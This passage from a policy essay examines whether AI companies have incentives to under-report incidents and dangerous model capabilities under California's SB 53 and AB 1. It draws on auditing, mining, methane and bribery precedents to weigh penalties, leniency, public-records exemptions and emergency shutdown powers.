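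Outside checks are worth little if the auditor depends on the company being checked. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts while earning more from its other work for the company than from the audit. Under the White House accord, companies will hire their own outside auditors. AB 1405 sets independence standards for auditors in California, and AB 1 would have the state assign the evaluators, so companies couldn't choose lenient ones. Even honest inspectors achieve very little if nobody acts on their findings, as happened at the Centralia mine.

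### When a report can hurt the company that files it

The drawback of these design choices is that a company has a reason to leave things out of a report that can lead to a fine or a shutdown. It may define an incident narrowly, avoid writing down what its staff suspect, or decide not to run a test whose result it would have to report. This problem is more serious for AI than for factories. Neighbours may smell solvent leaking from a valve even if nobody measures it, but a dangerous ability in an AI model may remain unknown to everyone, including the developer, until somebody tests for it.

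The histories give some support to this worry. After Congress tied a methane charge to reported emissions, oil and gas companies lobbied to weaken revised measurement rules that could have raised their totals. They had other reasons to dislike the rules, such as the cost of measuring, so the charge probably explains only part of the lobbying. The SEC's programme on foreign bribes, by contrast, usually spared companies that confessed, and more than 400 eventually did. But regulators can obtain reports without leniency, and companies may withhold information even when they face no penalties. Metabolife had no duty to report side effects and kept more than 14,000 records of customers' complaints largely to itself.

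SB 53 deals with part of the problem. According to the California Legislature's digest, the bill provides for civil penalties when a company fails to comply, so a company that reports an incident promptly is safer under this law than one that hides it. The reports are also exempt from the state's public-records law, which makes filing one less embarrassing but prevents journalists and researchers from using them the way campaigners used the toxics inventory and the EU's figures on ships. The state could make some of the information public by publishing totals by type of incident, though totals wouldn't identify a company with an unusually poor record.

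The proposed emergency powers would weaken companies' incentive to report promptly and honestly, because a report might lead to an order to switch off their most valuable product. AB 1 is meant to reduce the state's reliance on companies volunteering information by making risk assessments compulsory, placing evaluators inside the largest companies and strengthening protection for whistleblowers. Penalties for concealment would still have to outweigh the cost of a shutdown, and companies would have to believe they were likely to be caught.
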